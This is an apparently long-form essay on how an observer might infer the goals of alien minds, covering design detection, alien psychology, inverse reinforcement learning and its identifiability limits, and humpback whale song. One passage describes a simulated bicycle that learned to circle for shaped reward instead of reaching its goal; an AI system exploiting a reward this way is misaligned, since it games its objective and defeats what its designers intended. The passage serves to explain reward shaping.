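The symbol Σ means we add up the products for every goal the maker might have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lump of material could be in any of a million arrangements, that natural processes are equally likely to produce each one, and that only one is a set of working gears. If the makers' goals are completely disorderly, the makers are also equally likely to want any arrangement. The probability of gears is then one in a million whether or not anybody made them, so finding them is no evidence of a maker. Now suppose instead that goals tend to last, that one lasting goal in ten requires transmitting force, and that one maker in ten with such a goal uses gears. The probability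 of gears if somebody made the object is now one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times higher than if nobody did.

Yudkowsky compares completely disorderly goals to the snow on a television screen. An agent whose goals changed at random across time and place could not achieve them, and nobody could tell if it did. He expects only enough order to notice a pattern, without assuming that all minds want some particular thing or that a mind never changes its goals. If he saw the aliens making cheesecakes in many places and at many times, he would conclude that they like cheesecake.

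The same reasoning explains why the observer learns so little about the machine's purpose. The gears are evidence of a purpose that requires transmitting force, but not necessarily of any one such purpose over the others. She can recognise the machine without knowing its purpose because many purposes could have led to it, which is also why she cannot infer the purpose from the machine.

The visitors would have this problem with the composers' power stations. They could identify the turbines, estimate their output, and predict that the composers will store spare parts and guard the fuel supply. The turbines would look the same whether they powered the composition, a war or a laundry, but the visitors could follow the cables and find that much of the electricity goes to the composition.

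They could learn more from equipment that is useful only for the composition, if they knew what to look for. Suppose they find a hall with thousands of ceramic plates hanging from the ceiling, all slightly different and all finished with extreme precision. They can see that somebody made the plates with great care, but they can't think of a problem the plates would solve, so they don't know what makes one plate better than another.

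### Beehives, bombs and the weather

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether a beehive is evidence of intelligence. Another pointed out that evolution has produced meshed gears, electrical generators and gleaming surfaces without intelligence. Young planthoppers, for example, have toothed gears that keep their hind legs in step when they jump. Others recalled the watchmaker argument, which infers from the intricacy of living things that God designed them. Darwin showed that natural selection could produce that intricacy.

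These readers are right that a good solution may come from a process that is not intelligent, and Yudkowsky himself writes of "intelligence or any other optimization process". An observer needs further evidence to tell whether intelligence produced the solution. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Minsky (1985) proposes speed as that evidence. He thinks coral animals only appear to solve problems, though they build on a larger scale than the people who built the pyramids. By his rough figures, evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while humans needed hundreds of person-years. An oriole can build a nest using machinery that its genes put in its brain, but it can't use that machinery to solve a wide range of new problems.

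Visitors could easily apply Minsky's test if they saw the composers lose a bridge in a flood and replace it the next year with a new and better kind, but not if they found one machine on an empty planet.

If we call a set of gears well made because it holds together, we are already guessing what it is for. The guess is about makers in general. Most goals that last are easier to reach with tools that last, so the observer will be right more often than not, although she may be wrong about a particular machine. Another reader objected that a bomb is built to fly apart, but even a bomb has to hold together until somebody wants it to explode.

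The observer also has to know what nature can produce unaided. One reader gave the example of a salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces. The crystal is far simpler than a pile of mud, but the reader took it as clear evidence of design because salt naturally forms cubes. Visitors to an unfamiliar planet may not know which shapes the local minerals form.

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram is more pessimistic. In *A New Kind of Science*, he argues that we often fail to recognise a purpose even when somebody tells us what it is. He thinks we are normally convinced only when we can follow a chain of consequences that leads to purposes of our own.

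Many of his examples are cellular automata, which are simple programs that produce patterns. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule decides its next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. One of these rules, which he calls rule 30, produces a pattern so irregular that it seems to have no purpose. But people can use rule 30 to generate sequences that look random, and someone who knows this can see a purpose in the same pattern.

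Wolfram considers a test that would depend less on the observer. If a system is the simplest one that could produce a certain effect, perhaps somebody set it up to produce that effect. But traditional engineers rarely come close to the simplest possible system, a difficulty he discusses on the book's website, Wolfram Science. He also says that a natural process might find the simplest system by blind search. And he expects advanced technology to use more and more complex behaviour even for simple ends, so an artefact with a simple purpose may not look simple.

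Stephen Wolfram concludes that we recognise intelligence only in systems whose details happen to resemble our own. In the Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), he describes the weather as an alien intelligence because he thinks the swirling of a fluid is as sophisticated a computation as anything in a human brain. He is using "intelligence" to mean sophisticated computation rather than skill at finding means to ends, and nobody has found any end that a storm pursues.

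Wolfram's argument about purpose is stronger, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky's. We recognise the alien gears partly because we use gears ourselves, and the aliens have similar technology because they face the same physics when they want to move force from one place to another. We can therefore hope to recognise many instrumental purposes, at least if the aliens' technology is not too far beyond ours. A machine from a much older civilisation might look as purposeless to us as rule 30. Sharing our physics also does not give the aliens our final goals, so Wolfram's pessimism about recognising those seems justified.

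In the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Roadside Picnic*, aliens have visited Earth and gone, and people can understand little of what they left behind. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) presents the novel as a glimpse of what contact might be like, and expresses doubt that even our best methods could work out the motives of a civilisation much older than ours unless it chose to introduce itself.

### Ideas that every mind may need

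Minsky argues that limited resources push minds towards similar ideas, much as physics pushes engineers towards similar machines. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. The idea of a thing helps it manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal helps it manage time. In his example, a scene has 50 features, which can form about a quadrillion combinations. A creature that reacted to whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. If it divides scenes into things, it can recognise those that reappear.

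Minsky also argues that certain ideas have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once began working through all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest. Among the first few thousand, some programs stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky concludes that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will find counting early. It would find processes similar to counting, but not the same, only much later, because they would have to be far more complicated.

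Arithmetic is also hard to alter. Minsky asks readers to suppose that 139 and 145 are the same number. The difference between them is 6, so 6 must equal zero, and 4 plus 5 makes 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but a shepherd couldn't keep track of sheep with one.

He calls his own arguments "very weak", and going from a few thousand small programs to every evolving mind is certainly a long step. Even if all minds find arithmetic, they may not do much with it. The zoologist Kershenbaum (2021), in *Hitting the Books*, accepts that the laws of mathematics are the same everywhere but argues that a species' body, surroundings and history affect which parts it discovers and considers important.

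Kershenbaum imagines ants that can move only on the surface of a tiny globe. An ant that walks all the way round through both poles has followed a circle. Its shortest way across that circle is along half the equator, which is half the length of the circle. Dividing the distance round by the distance across therefore gives the ant 2, where we would expect 3.14159. We would agree with the ant's calculation if we measured the same paths, but we would probably not have thought of measuring them. Humans developed much of their mathematics to build temples and aqueducts and to aim catapults, so a species without religion or war might care about different problems.

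Wolfram similarly doubts that every advanced intelligence would find prime numbers significant. He argues that very little human technology depends on them. Internet encryption is an important exception, but a species would need it only if it wanted to keep secrets.

If Minsky is right, the visitors will share some useful concepts with the composers, such as number, cause and goal, and so will be more likely to be able to state what the composers want. For example, if the composers wanted every section of the work to have a prime number of parts, the visitors would understand this goal. But they could not have predicted it from the fact that both species can count. We could accept Minsky's argument that intelligent aliens will have the idea of a goal and still not know what their goals are.

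He also accepts that his arguments may hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, when a species is still concerned with survival, communication and control over the physical world. After that, we may be unable to sympathise with what it finds important. This limitation is serious because any civilisation we meet is likely to be old. Lane estimates that the median potentially habitable planet in our galaxy is about two billion years older than Earth.

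### What natural selection would leave behind

We can use instrumental reasoning to infer what a species is likely to want as a means to other goals. We may also be able to infer some of the things it wants for their own sake from evolution because, as Heylighen pointed out, selection builds likes and dislikes into animals. Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators, reproduction or the protection of offspring. If its species is social, it may also be loyal to its group, resent those who take without contributing, and care about its reputation.

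These guesses assume that natural selection shapes minds on other planets as it does on Earth. In *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, the psychologists Döbler and Carbon (2024) accept this assumption and ask what a species must be like to produce technology we could detect from light years away. Its ancestors must have survived, and it must be able to reshape its surroundings. It is probably social, since large projects are much easier when individuals divide the work and pass on what they know.

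Döbler and Carbon contrast this method with assuming that aliens will do something because humans have done it. Their example is Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that at least one other species would probably share the human habit of colonising. Since nobody has colonised the galaxy, he concluded that there are no extraterrestrials. They object that human behaviour alone can't show that a behaviour is universal, and that we also need to know what conditions lead to it.

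To make more specific predictions, an observer needs to know how the species lives. *Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984), a speculative article in the magazine *Analog*, takes examples from sociobiology, the study of how evolution shapes social behaviour. Animals tend to defend territories when food is spread evenly, and to form hierarchies when it occurs in clumps that a few can monopolise. Parental love is most useful to warm-blooded animals with few offspring that are born helpless and have a lot to learn. If the composers had one helpless child every ten years, the visitors could reasonably expect them to love their children for their own sake. They should be much less confident if the composers laid thousands of eggs.

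Such rules give only rough predictions, as Freitas's own account of the octopus shows. An octopus may lay 250,000 eggs, and the young get no care once they hatch, but the mother often starves to death while guarding the eggs. Two animals can also respond to the same need in opposite ways. A hungry mammal becomes restless and searches for food, whereas a hungry octopus, by Freitas's account, waits in its den and becomes less likely to attack passing prey. He concludes that the octopus has almost no emotions by the standards of mammals, though biologists today would be more cautious about that.

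Freitas also invents an emotion that humans do not have, felt by an intelligent animal that is very sensitive to humidity and air pressure. When the weather turns bad, the animal burrows furiously, smears tree sap on its pelt, performs territorial ceremonies and mates with every female nearby. Human visitors might see this as madness, lust or fear, but the animal is "feeling badweather". With a barometer, the visitors could learn to predict this behavior, and a biologist might explain how it helped the animal's ancestors to survive. So humans can predict an emotion and explain its causes even if it is unfamiliar to them.

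More fundamentally, alien intelligence could have evolved for a different reason than ours. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, argue that human intelligence compensates for our lack of natural weapons and other defences. If intelligence can evolve in an animal that already has such defences, they expect it to be very different from ours and probably to serve different goals.

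It is doubtful that human intelligence evolved mainly for defence, and elephants and killer whales show that intelligence can evolve in animals that are well equipped to defend themselves. It is harder to infer what such animals would want if they became as intelligent as we are, because a species can put its intelligence to new uses, as humans do when they fill in tax returns. Szocik and Abylkasymova also suggest that aliens may use their bodies to solve problems that we solve by thinking. A species with thick fur, for example, needs warmth as much as we do but may never build a heating system. Such differences would make instrumental goals harder to recognise too.

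Freitas reports a comparison by the biologist Edward O. Wilson that gives some idea of how much could vary. Wilson took a list of features that the anthropologist George Murdock had found across human cultures and made up a similar list for an imaginary society of intelligent insects. About thirty items are on both lists, including education, law, medicine, trade and toolmaking. The insects also have soldier castes, cannibalism and mutual regurgitation, but no dancing, decorative art, games, sports or jokes.

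Wilson's list is an educated guess by someone who studied insects, and the etiquette and hospitality he gives his ants may owe something to human habits. Still, many of the shared items are useful to almost any large society. Wilson could also easily imagine a complex society without art or play, which a human observer might have expected in any civilisation.

### Why nobody would have predicted number theory

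If an alien biologist had studied our ancestors a hundred thousand years ago and understood perfectly how natural selection had shaped them, she could have explained why they were curious and why they wanted status. Exploring their surroundings helped them find food and notice dangers, and status brought them allies and mates. She could have predicted that their descendants would be curious and ambitious too. If she had accepted Minsky's argument, she might even have predicted that they would learn to count.

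She would not have predicted that some humans would spend their lives studying prime numbers, often without any practical use in mind, or that others would admire them for it. Curiosity and ambition help explain why people do this, but people can satisfy the same motives through theology, chess or growing tulips. Her knowledge of human evolution would have given her little reason to expect one of these pursuits over another.

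Natural selection favours wants that lead to surviving offspring in a species' own surroundings, whatever those wants would lead to in very different ones. The taste for sweet things that led our ancestors to ripe fruit now leads us to confectionery. Döbler and Carbon similarly argue that, in space travel, we cannot assume behaviour that worked well on a planet will work equally well away from it. Cultures can change people's surroundings in a few generations, usually much faster than selection can change what people want. To predict number theory, the alien biologist would have had to foresee writing, schools and the problems that earlier mathematicians left unsolved.

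Instrumental reasoning fails here for a different reason. Spare food and energy are useful for almost any goal, so we can expect an intelligent species to want them but cannot predict what it will use them for. Before landing, the visitors could have guessed that the composers would have a power supply, and perhaps that they would compete for status and care for their young. They would have had no particular reason to expect the composers to put most of their effort into a piece of music.

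Human purposes have changed a great deal even in the last few centuries. In his Wolfram Institute essay, Wolfram says it would be hard to explain to someone from a few hundred years ago why people walk on treadmills or trade cryptocurrencies. A farmer in 1700 could probably understand the treadmill if we told him that the walker sits at a desk all day and worries about his health. Cryptocurrency would take longer, but we could eventually explain that many of the traders hope to get rich. Both explanations end with something the farmer wants too. If the composers want their composition for its own sake, they may not be able to give the visitors such an explanation.

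## Working out a goal from behaviour

Once the visitors have landed, they can watch what the composers do, which is how people usually find out what strangers want. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, give the example of a driver who sees someone walking straight up to a pedestrian crossing. The driver concludes that the person wants to cross the street, which is quicker than working out where her legs will take her. Korinek and Balwit are writing about the goals of AI systems, and they think we can predict what an agent will do in a given environment from its goals, and infer its goals from what it does.

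They add that such descriptions can be too simple for humans, whose goals compete and change. But inferring a goal from behaviour is also hard when an agent has one fixed goal and pursues it with perfect skill. The goal usually determines what the agent will do, but many other goals could have led to the same behaviour. The driver can infer pedestrians' goals because she already knows a great deal about pedestrians, while the visitors have no such knowledge of the composers.

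### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a computer program a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with an agent's choices and looks for a reward function that would make them sensible. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought robots might learn tasks from experts this way, and they also hoped to find out what reward a "natural system" was pursuing. Researchers have since used the method to study animals, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023).

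The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that a given action in state s will lead to a given next state s′. The reward function R gives a number to what happens at each step. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. An agent with a γ of 0.9 cares nine-tenths as much about a reward one step away as about the same reward now. It tries to make the following total as large as it can expect to:

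R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ the reward on the second, and so on. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total.

In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the observer knows everything in the model except the reward function R. She also knows the agent's policy and assumes that it is the best one. She can then reject any candidate reward function under which the agent could have done better by acting differently in some state. Ng and Russell showed that this test amounts to a set of linear inequalities, so the candidates that pass form a connected region, which contains the true reward function but always contains others too.

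### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Suppose a reward function gives an agent 5 in every state. The agent gets the same total whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer has seen. Alien composers may have worked on a composition for generations, but their behaviour is still consistent with the hypothesis that they don't care about anything.

To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the observer an answer, but it is only a rule of thumb. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no number of experiments can rule out indifference, because an indifferent agent may do anything, including behaving exactly like an agent that cares. An observer can still use common sense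 to judge indifference unlikely. If an indifferent composer chose at random each morning between composing and sleeping, she would compose a hundred days in a row about once in 10^30 attempts. However, this assumes that indifferent agents behave randomly, and one that followed a fixed habit would not.

Some of the other ambiguity is harmless. If we double all the rewards, or add 3 to each, the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars.

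In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a less obvious kind of ambiguity, which they described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose we assign each state a number, called its potential, and change the agent's reward at each step by adding the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves. "Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" proved that the best policy stays the same whatever potentials we choose.

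For example, an animal with a γ of 0.9 can walk from its home to a lake over a hill or through a marsh. The hill has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. When the animal reaches the hill, it gets an extra 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. When it goes on to the lake, it gets an extra 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which counts as −4.5 because it comes one step later, so the two extras cancel. If the animal stays on the hill instead, it gets an extra 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 at every step, and these losses, discounted and added up for ever, also come to −4.5. The hill route is therefore exactly as attractive as it was before.

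The extra rewards have to balance in this way. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle learning to ride to a goal on its right. It loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at the goal. If the trainer adds 3 points for every step to the right and takes nothing away for steps to the left, the bicycle can earn more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle did learn to circle its starting point, at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. If the trainer in Klassen's example uses potentials, the bicycle loses 3 points for each step to the left, so it gains nothing by circling.

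The hill example also shows why an observer has difficulty separating final goals from instrumental ones. Under the original reward function, the animal may care only about the lake, so the hill is at most a way of getting there. Under the altered one, it likes arriving on the hill for its own sake and dislikes leaving. The animal walks the same path in either case. Similarly, a composer who cares only about the finished work may behave exactly like one who enjoys completing each section but later feels displeasure that offsets the enjoyment.

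Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in a single environment leaves the potentials undetermined however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for a much wider class of environments, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards in situations the agent never reaches. If the composers have never run out of clay, the visitors cannot tell from their behaviour how much they would mind running out.

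### Changing the surroundings

The observer can often learn more by watching the same agent somewhere else. Amin and Singh give an example with a small maze. From every square, an agent takes the shortest path to a square called x. It goes through another square, y, whenever that adds no steps, so it may want only x, or it may want y a little as well. The observer moves the walls and finds that the agent does value y. In another maze, where x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y instead. The observer now knows something about how much the agent values x relative to y.

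If the observer could build any environment she liked, she could measure the reward of every state. In Amin and Singh's method, she first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until she finds the ones it likes most and least. She then offers it a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between those two. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the state it is in is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The observer can run many of these tests at once, so she needs few experiments even when there are many states.

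Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version, in which the observer could only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares. In each simulation, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tested 1,300 ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and on average, even the best misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5. When the program chose mazes that it expected to be informative, this largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with about 0.97 for mazes picked at random.

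Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best one. How often such an agent chooses an action shows how strongly the agent prefers that action. They proved that an observer can recover such an agent's reward function, except for an added constant, if she sees the agent act with two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

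The hill example shows why this works. The extra rewards of 4.5 and −5 cancel for an animal with a γ of 0.9. If the animal becomes more patient and γ rises to 0.95, they add up to 4.5 − 4.75 = −0.25, and it will go over the hill slightly less often than an animal that never had them. A change in the landscape can also stop the rewards from cancelling if they are attached to actions. Suppose the animal gets the extra 4.5 for walking north from home, because north leads to the hill. If a landslide then diverts the path to the marsh, the animal will still get the 4.5 but no longer get the −5 for leaving the hill, so it will walk north more often.

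Seeing behaviour in a second environment does not always help an observer identify the goal. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), she still cannot tell two reward functions apart if she can choose potentials for each environment that make them look the same in both. The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. What an observer learns in one grid applies to both, but what she learns in the other can mislead her when the layout changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives a general framework for working out how much ambiguity different sources of data leave and how much combining them reduces it.

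Some of this research concerns agents that live in groups, as the composers do. A composer may work because she likes the composition or because the others like it and she cares about them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) models each agent as having its own rewards plus some degree of concern for those of others. An observer cannot separate an agent's own rewards from its concern for others unless she sees the agents in several different groups, even if she already knows how altruistic everyone is. Seeing them in several groups also lets her work out how altruistic they are.

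The visitors cannot rebuild the planet the way an experimenter rebuilds a maze, but they may not need to. Composers move between groups, harvests fail, and floods close workshops, and each change gives the visitors another environment to compare. The composers might even help by demonstrating their goals. But *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the basic ambiguity about a demonstrator's goals remains if the demonstrator acts in only one environment, even when trying to help.

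### An agent that may be bad at getting what it wants

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its goal to its behaviour. It may always choose the best action, or it may make random mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong, whose narrower version of the orthogonality thesis came up earlier, and Sören Mindermann asked what happens without this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and blunders, and it turns the reward function into a policy π:

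p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. This is a little like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

A composer who spends every day improving a composition may want it to be good and be skilled at making it good. Or she may want it to be bad but be perfectly irrational, always choosing the action that most defeats her purpose. Or she may want nothing and act from habit in every situation. Her behaviour would be the same in all three cases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if the observer is free to choose the planner, which is the process that turns a goal into actions.

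Observing the composers in more environments will not help, because all three would do the same thing in every one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what the agent would do in every possible situation, and she still cannot state its goal. Natural selection offers little help either, because it acts on what animals do, and the perfectly irrational composer does whatever the rational one does.

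This matters once the visitors want to help the composers, because they would help the first by giving her better tools and the second by burning the score. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the harm is at least half as great as the greatest harm the helper could have done under any reward function. Every reward function fits what the helper has seen, so the helper cannot rule that one out.

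### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

Most people would dismiss the perfectly irrational composer as a far-fetched explanation. Scientists often reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function.

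Such a description is enough to calculate the composer's policy, so a program that produces it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The account based on habit is hardly longer than the policy's program, because it adds only an instruction to follow the policy and a reward of zero. Describing the composer as perfectly irrational instead of rational adds only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. Occam's razor therefore cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, and the account based on habit may well be simpler than either.

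In their view, a realistic account has to be longer because it must specify which of an agent's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers before saying how much they would pay for various goods, and the digits affected the prices they gave. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe a shopper's real preferences, we would have to state the size of the effect for each product, and do the same for every other bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change her mind when someone argues with her.

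This part of the argument is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Somebody may find a short account of human irrationality, but the same account with both signs reversed would be nearly as short. The proof also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct account is a single character. But only someone who already knew the correct account could choose that language.

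Assuming simplicity helps more when the observer already knows how the agent plans. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, starts from a formula for all the reward functions that fit a policy and narrows them down by assuming that the true one has a simple structure. Because the planner is fixed, the observer cannot reverse it.

### Assumptions that would settle it

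Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already have these, since we constantly judge what others want and often agree. But we have tried them only on humans and some familiar animals.

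One common assumption, called noisy rationality, is that agents make random mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out both the perfectly irrational composer and the one who follows a habit, but it fails when the mistakes are systematic. If the composers always underestimate how long a section will take, and so leave half of their sections unfinished, an observer who assumes that mistakes are random may conclude that they like unfinished sections. Armstrong and Mindermann report that human biases cause this kind of error.

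A weaker assumption is that an agent is rational but that paying attention takes effort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives inequalities that an agent's choices in several environments satisfy if, and only if, those choices are consistent with this assumption. So the visitors could at least find out if the composers' choices are inconsistent with it. If the choices are consistent, the inequalities give a range of possible goals rather than a single one.

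The observer could also learn how agents plan by studying some whose goals she knows, which is the approach of *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). The visitors do not know for certain what any composer wants, but they can make a few reasonable guesses based on evolution, such as that a starving composer probably wants food. They could watch how hungry composers look for food, what they overlook, and how far ahead they plan, and then assume that composers write music in a similar way. Many people take more care over their art than over finding food, but this assumption seems the best starting point available to the visitors.

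A wrong assumption about how an agent plans can badly distort the goal inferred from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relationship between human preferences and human behaviour is complicated, and *Supervised Reward Inference* warns that the inferred goal can be very sensitive to errors in the model of that relationship. There is no reason to expect the relationship to be simpler for the composers.

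Finally, the observer could look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who stays in a hand against an opponent who has been playing with great confidence. Her own hand is so strong that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it. She may want the money, and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Staying in makes sense for either goal, although the goals are opposites. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. The visitors would have to identify the parts of a composer's brain before they could learn her goal from them.

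### Testing the composers

Suppose the visitors make the assumptions they need, including, as with the gears, that goals last long enough to produce a pattern. They give a probability of 1/3 to each of three hypotheses: the composers want the finished work, they want to take part in making it, or they want the status it brings.

They know that the composers have devoted years to the work. But people who wanted any of these three things would have done that, so the observation is equally likely under each hypothesis and does not change their probabilities. Another ten years of watching the same thing would not either.

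The visitors therefore look for a situation in which the hypotheses lead to different predictions. They use a computer to produce a passage that the composers judge to be better than their own, and offer it as a replacement. Composers who want the finished work should usually accept. Those who want to take part would lose some of their work, and those who want status would get no credit for a passage by strangers. The composers accept the replacement.

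Later, a snowstorm cuts off one group for the winter. They go on composing, even though nobody can hear them or will ever find out what they did. We would expect this if they want to take part, and it is fairly likely if they hope to use the results in the finished work, but it would be odd if they were after status. The visitors apply Bayes's rule to each observation in turn.

| What the composers want (all numbers invented) | Probability at the start | Chance of accepting the passage | Probability after they accept | Chance of composing unheard | Probability after they compose unheard |
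|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished work | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| To take part | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Status | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The visitors have learned more from two observations than from years of watching the composers at work. They have almost ruled out status as the composers' goal, and they think it more likely than not that the composers want the finished work. The second observation barely changed the probability of that leading hypothesis, but it raised the probability that the composers want to take part from 0.18 to 0.27.

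However, the result depends on the likelihoods, which include the visitors' assumptions about how composers pursue their goals. A composer who wanted status might accept the passage because refusing a gift would look petty, and she might practise alone all winter to impress everyone in the spring. If the visitors raise the two likelihoods for status to 0.7 and 0.8 for these reasons, the final probability of status rises from 0.01 to 0.46 and it becomes the leading hypothesis, even though the composers' behaviour is the same.

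The visitors may also be wrong about what the composers believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that several pictures of the world may fit an agent's behaviour but lead to different actions when circumstances change. Suppose the composers believe that the dead can hear everything, and they want to please the dead. They would be glad of a better passage, and they would keep composing in the snow, where the visitors see no audience, because they believe the dead are listening.

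This fourth goal was not on the list. If the visitors had included it, given all four goals a probability of 1/4, and set both of its likelihoods at 0.9, its final probability would have been about 0.55, and that of the finished work would have dropped from 0.72 to 0.32. Bayes's rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the observer supplies, so the figure of 0.72 holds only if one of the original three is right. An observer may leave out the true goal because she did not think of it or because she lacks a concept needed to state it. The visitors could add "something else" to their list, but they would then have to estimate how likely composers who want something else are to accept the passage, and they have no way to do that.

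## Whale song and prehistoric remains as real cases

Biologists who study humpback whales are in much the same position as the visitors. All the males in a population sing nearly the same long song and keep changing it, and the song is probably as close to the composers' work as anything another species on Earth produces. Biologists have analysed recordings of it for more than fifty years and still disagree about what it is for. Archaeologists have the same trouble with some of what Neanderthals and early modern humans left in caves.

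### A song that males learn from one another

The biologist Roger Payne and Scott McVay, a Princeton administrator, studied underwater recordings that a Navy engineer had made (Yandell, *The Mystery of Whale Song*). In *Songs of Humpback Whales*, Payne and McVay (1971) reported that a humpback makes a series of sounds lasting 7 to 30 minutes, which they called a song, and then repeats it with considerable precision. Payne explained in National Geographic's *These unearthly whale songs helped save humpbacks from extinction* that by "song" he meant only a regular sequence of repeated sounds, such as frogs and crickets make, so the word doesn't imply any particular purpose.

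Allen describes whale song as having several levels. Single sounds make up a phrase, a repeated phrase makes a theme, and four to seven themes in a consistent order make a song. All the males in a population sing the current version, which in most populations changes gradually every year.

Sometimes the song changes much faster. *Cultural revolution in whale songs* (Noad, Cato and colleagues, 2000) described how the whales off eastern Australia completely abandoned their song for a new one. According to Scientific American's *Whale Song Revolution*, the team recorded whales migrating past southeast Queensland between 1995 and 1998 and analysed 1,057 hours of song. At first only two of 82 whales sang the new song, which came from the population off the west coast, in the Indian Ocean. Less than two years later, BBC News reported, all the males had switched to it. A few whales from the west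 had apparently brought it east. Genes cannot spread through a whale population in two years, so the eastern males must have learned the song by listening.

Garland and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic horizontal cultural transmission of humpback whale song at the ocean basin scale*, tracked such changes across six populations, from eastern Australia to French Polynesia, over 11 years. New songs repeatedly spread eastwards from one population to the next. This gives biologists some predictive understanding, since they can use this year's song in the west to guess what whales further east may sing later.

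Allen and her colleagues followed the song of eastern Australian humpback whales for 13 consecutive years. The song tended to grow more complex until a different song replaced it, and the replacement was always simpler. Allen suggests that the whales can learn only a limited amount of new material (University of Queensland, *Humpback whale songs simplified during 'cultural revolutions'*, 2018).

### Statistics that look like language

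Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, looked for something like words in eight years of recordings of whale song from New Caledonia. A baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins, although speakers rarely pause between them. One clue is that the next sound is usually easier to predict in the middle of a word than at its end. Arnon and colleagues divided the song into parts using methods based on how infants find words, then counted how often each part occurred.

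The parts of whale song followed Zipf's law, a pattern found in human languages. In the law's simplest form, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on.

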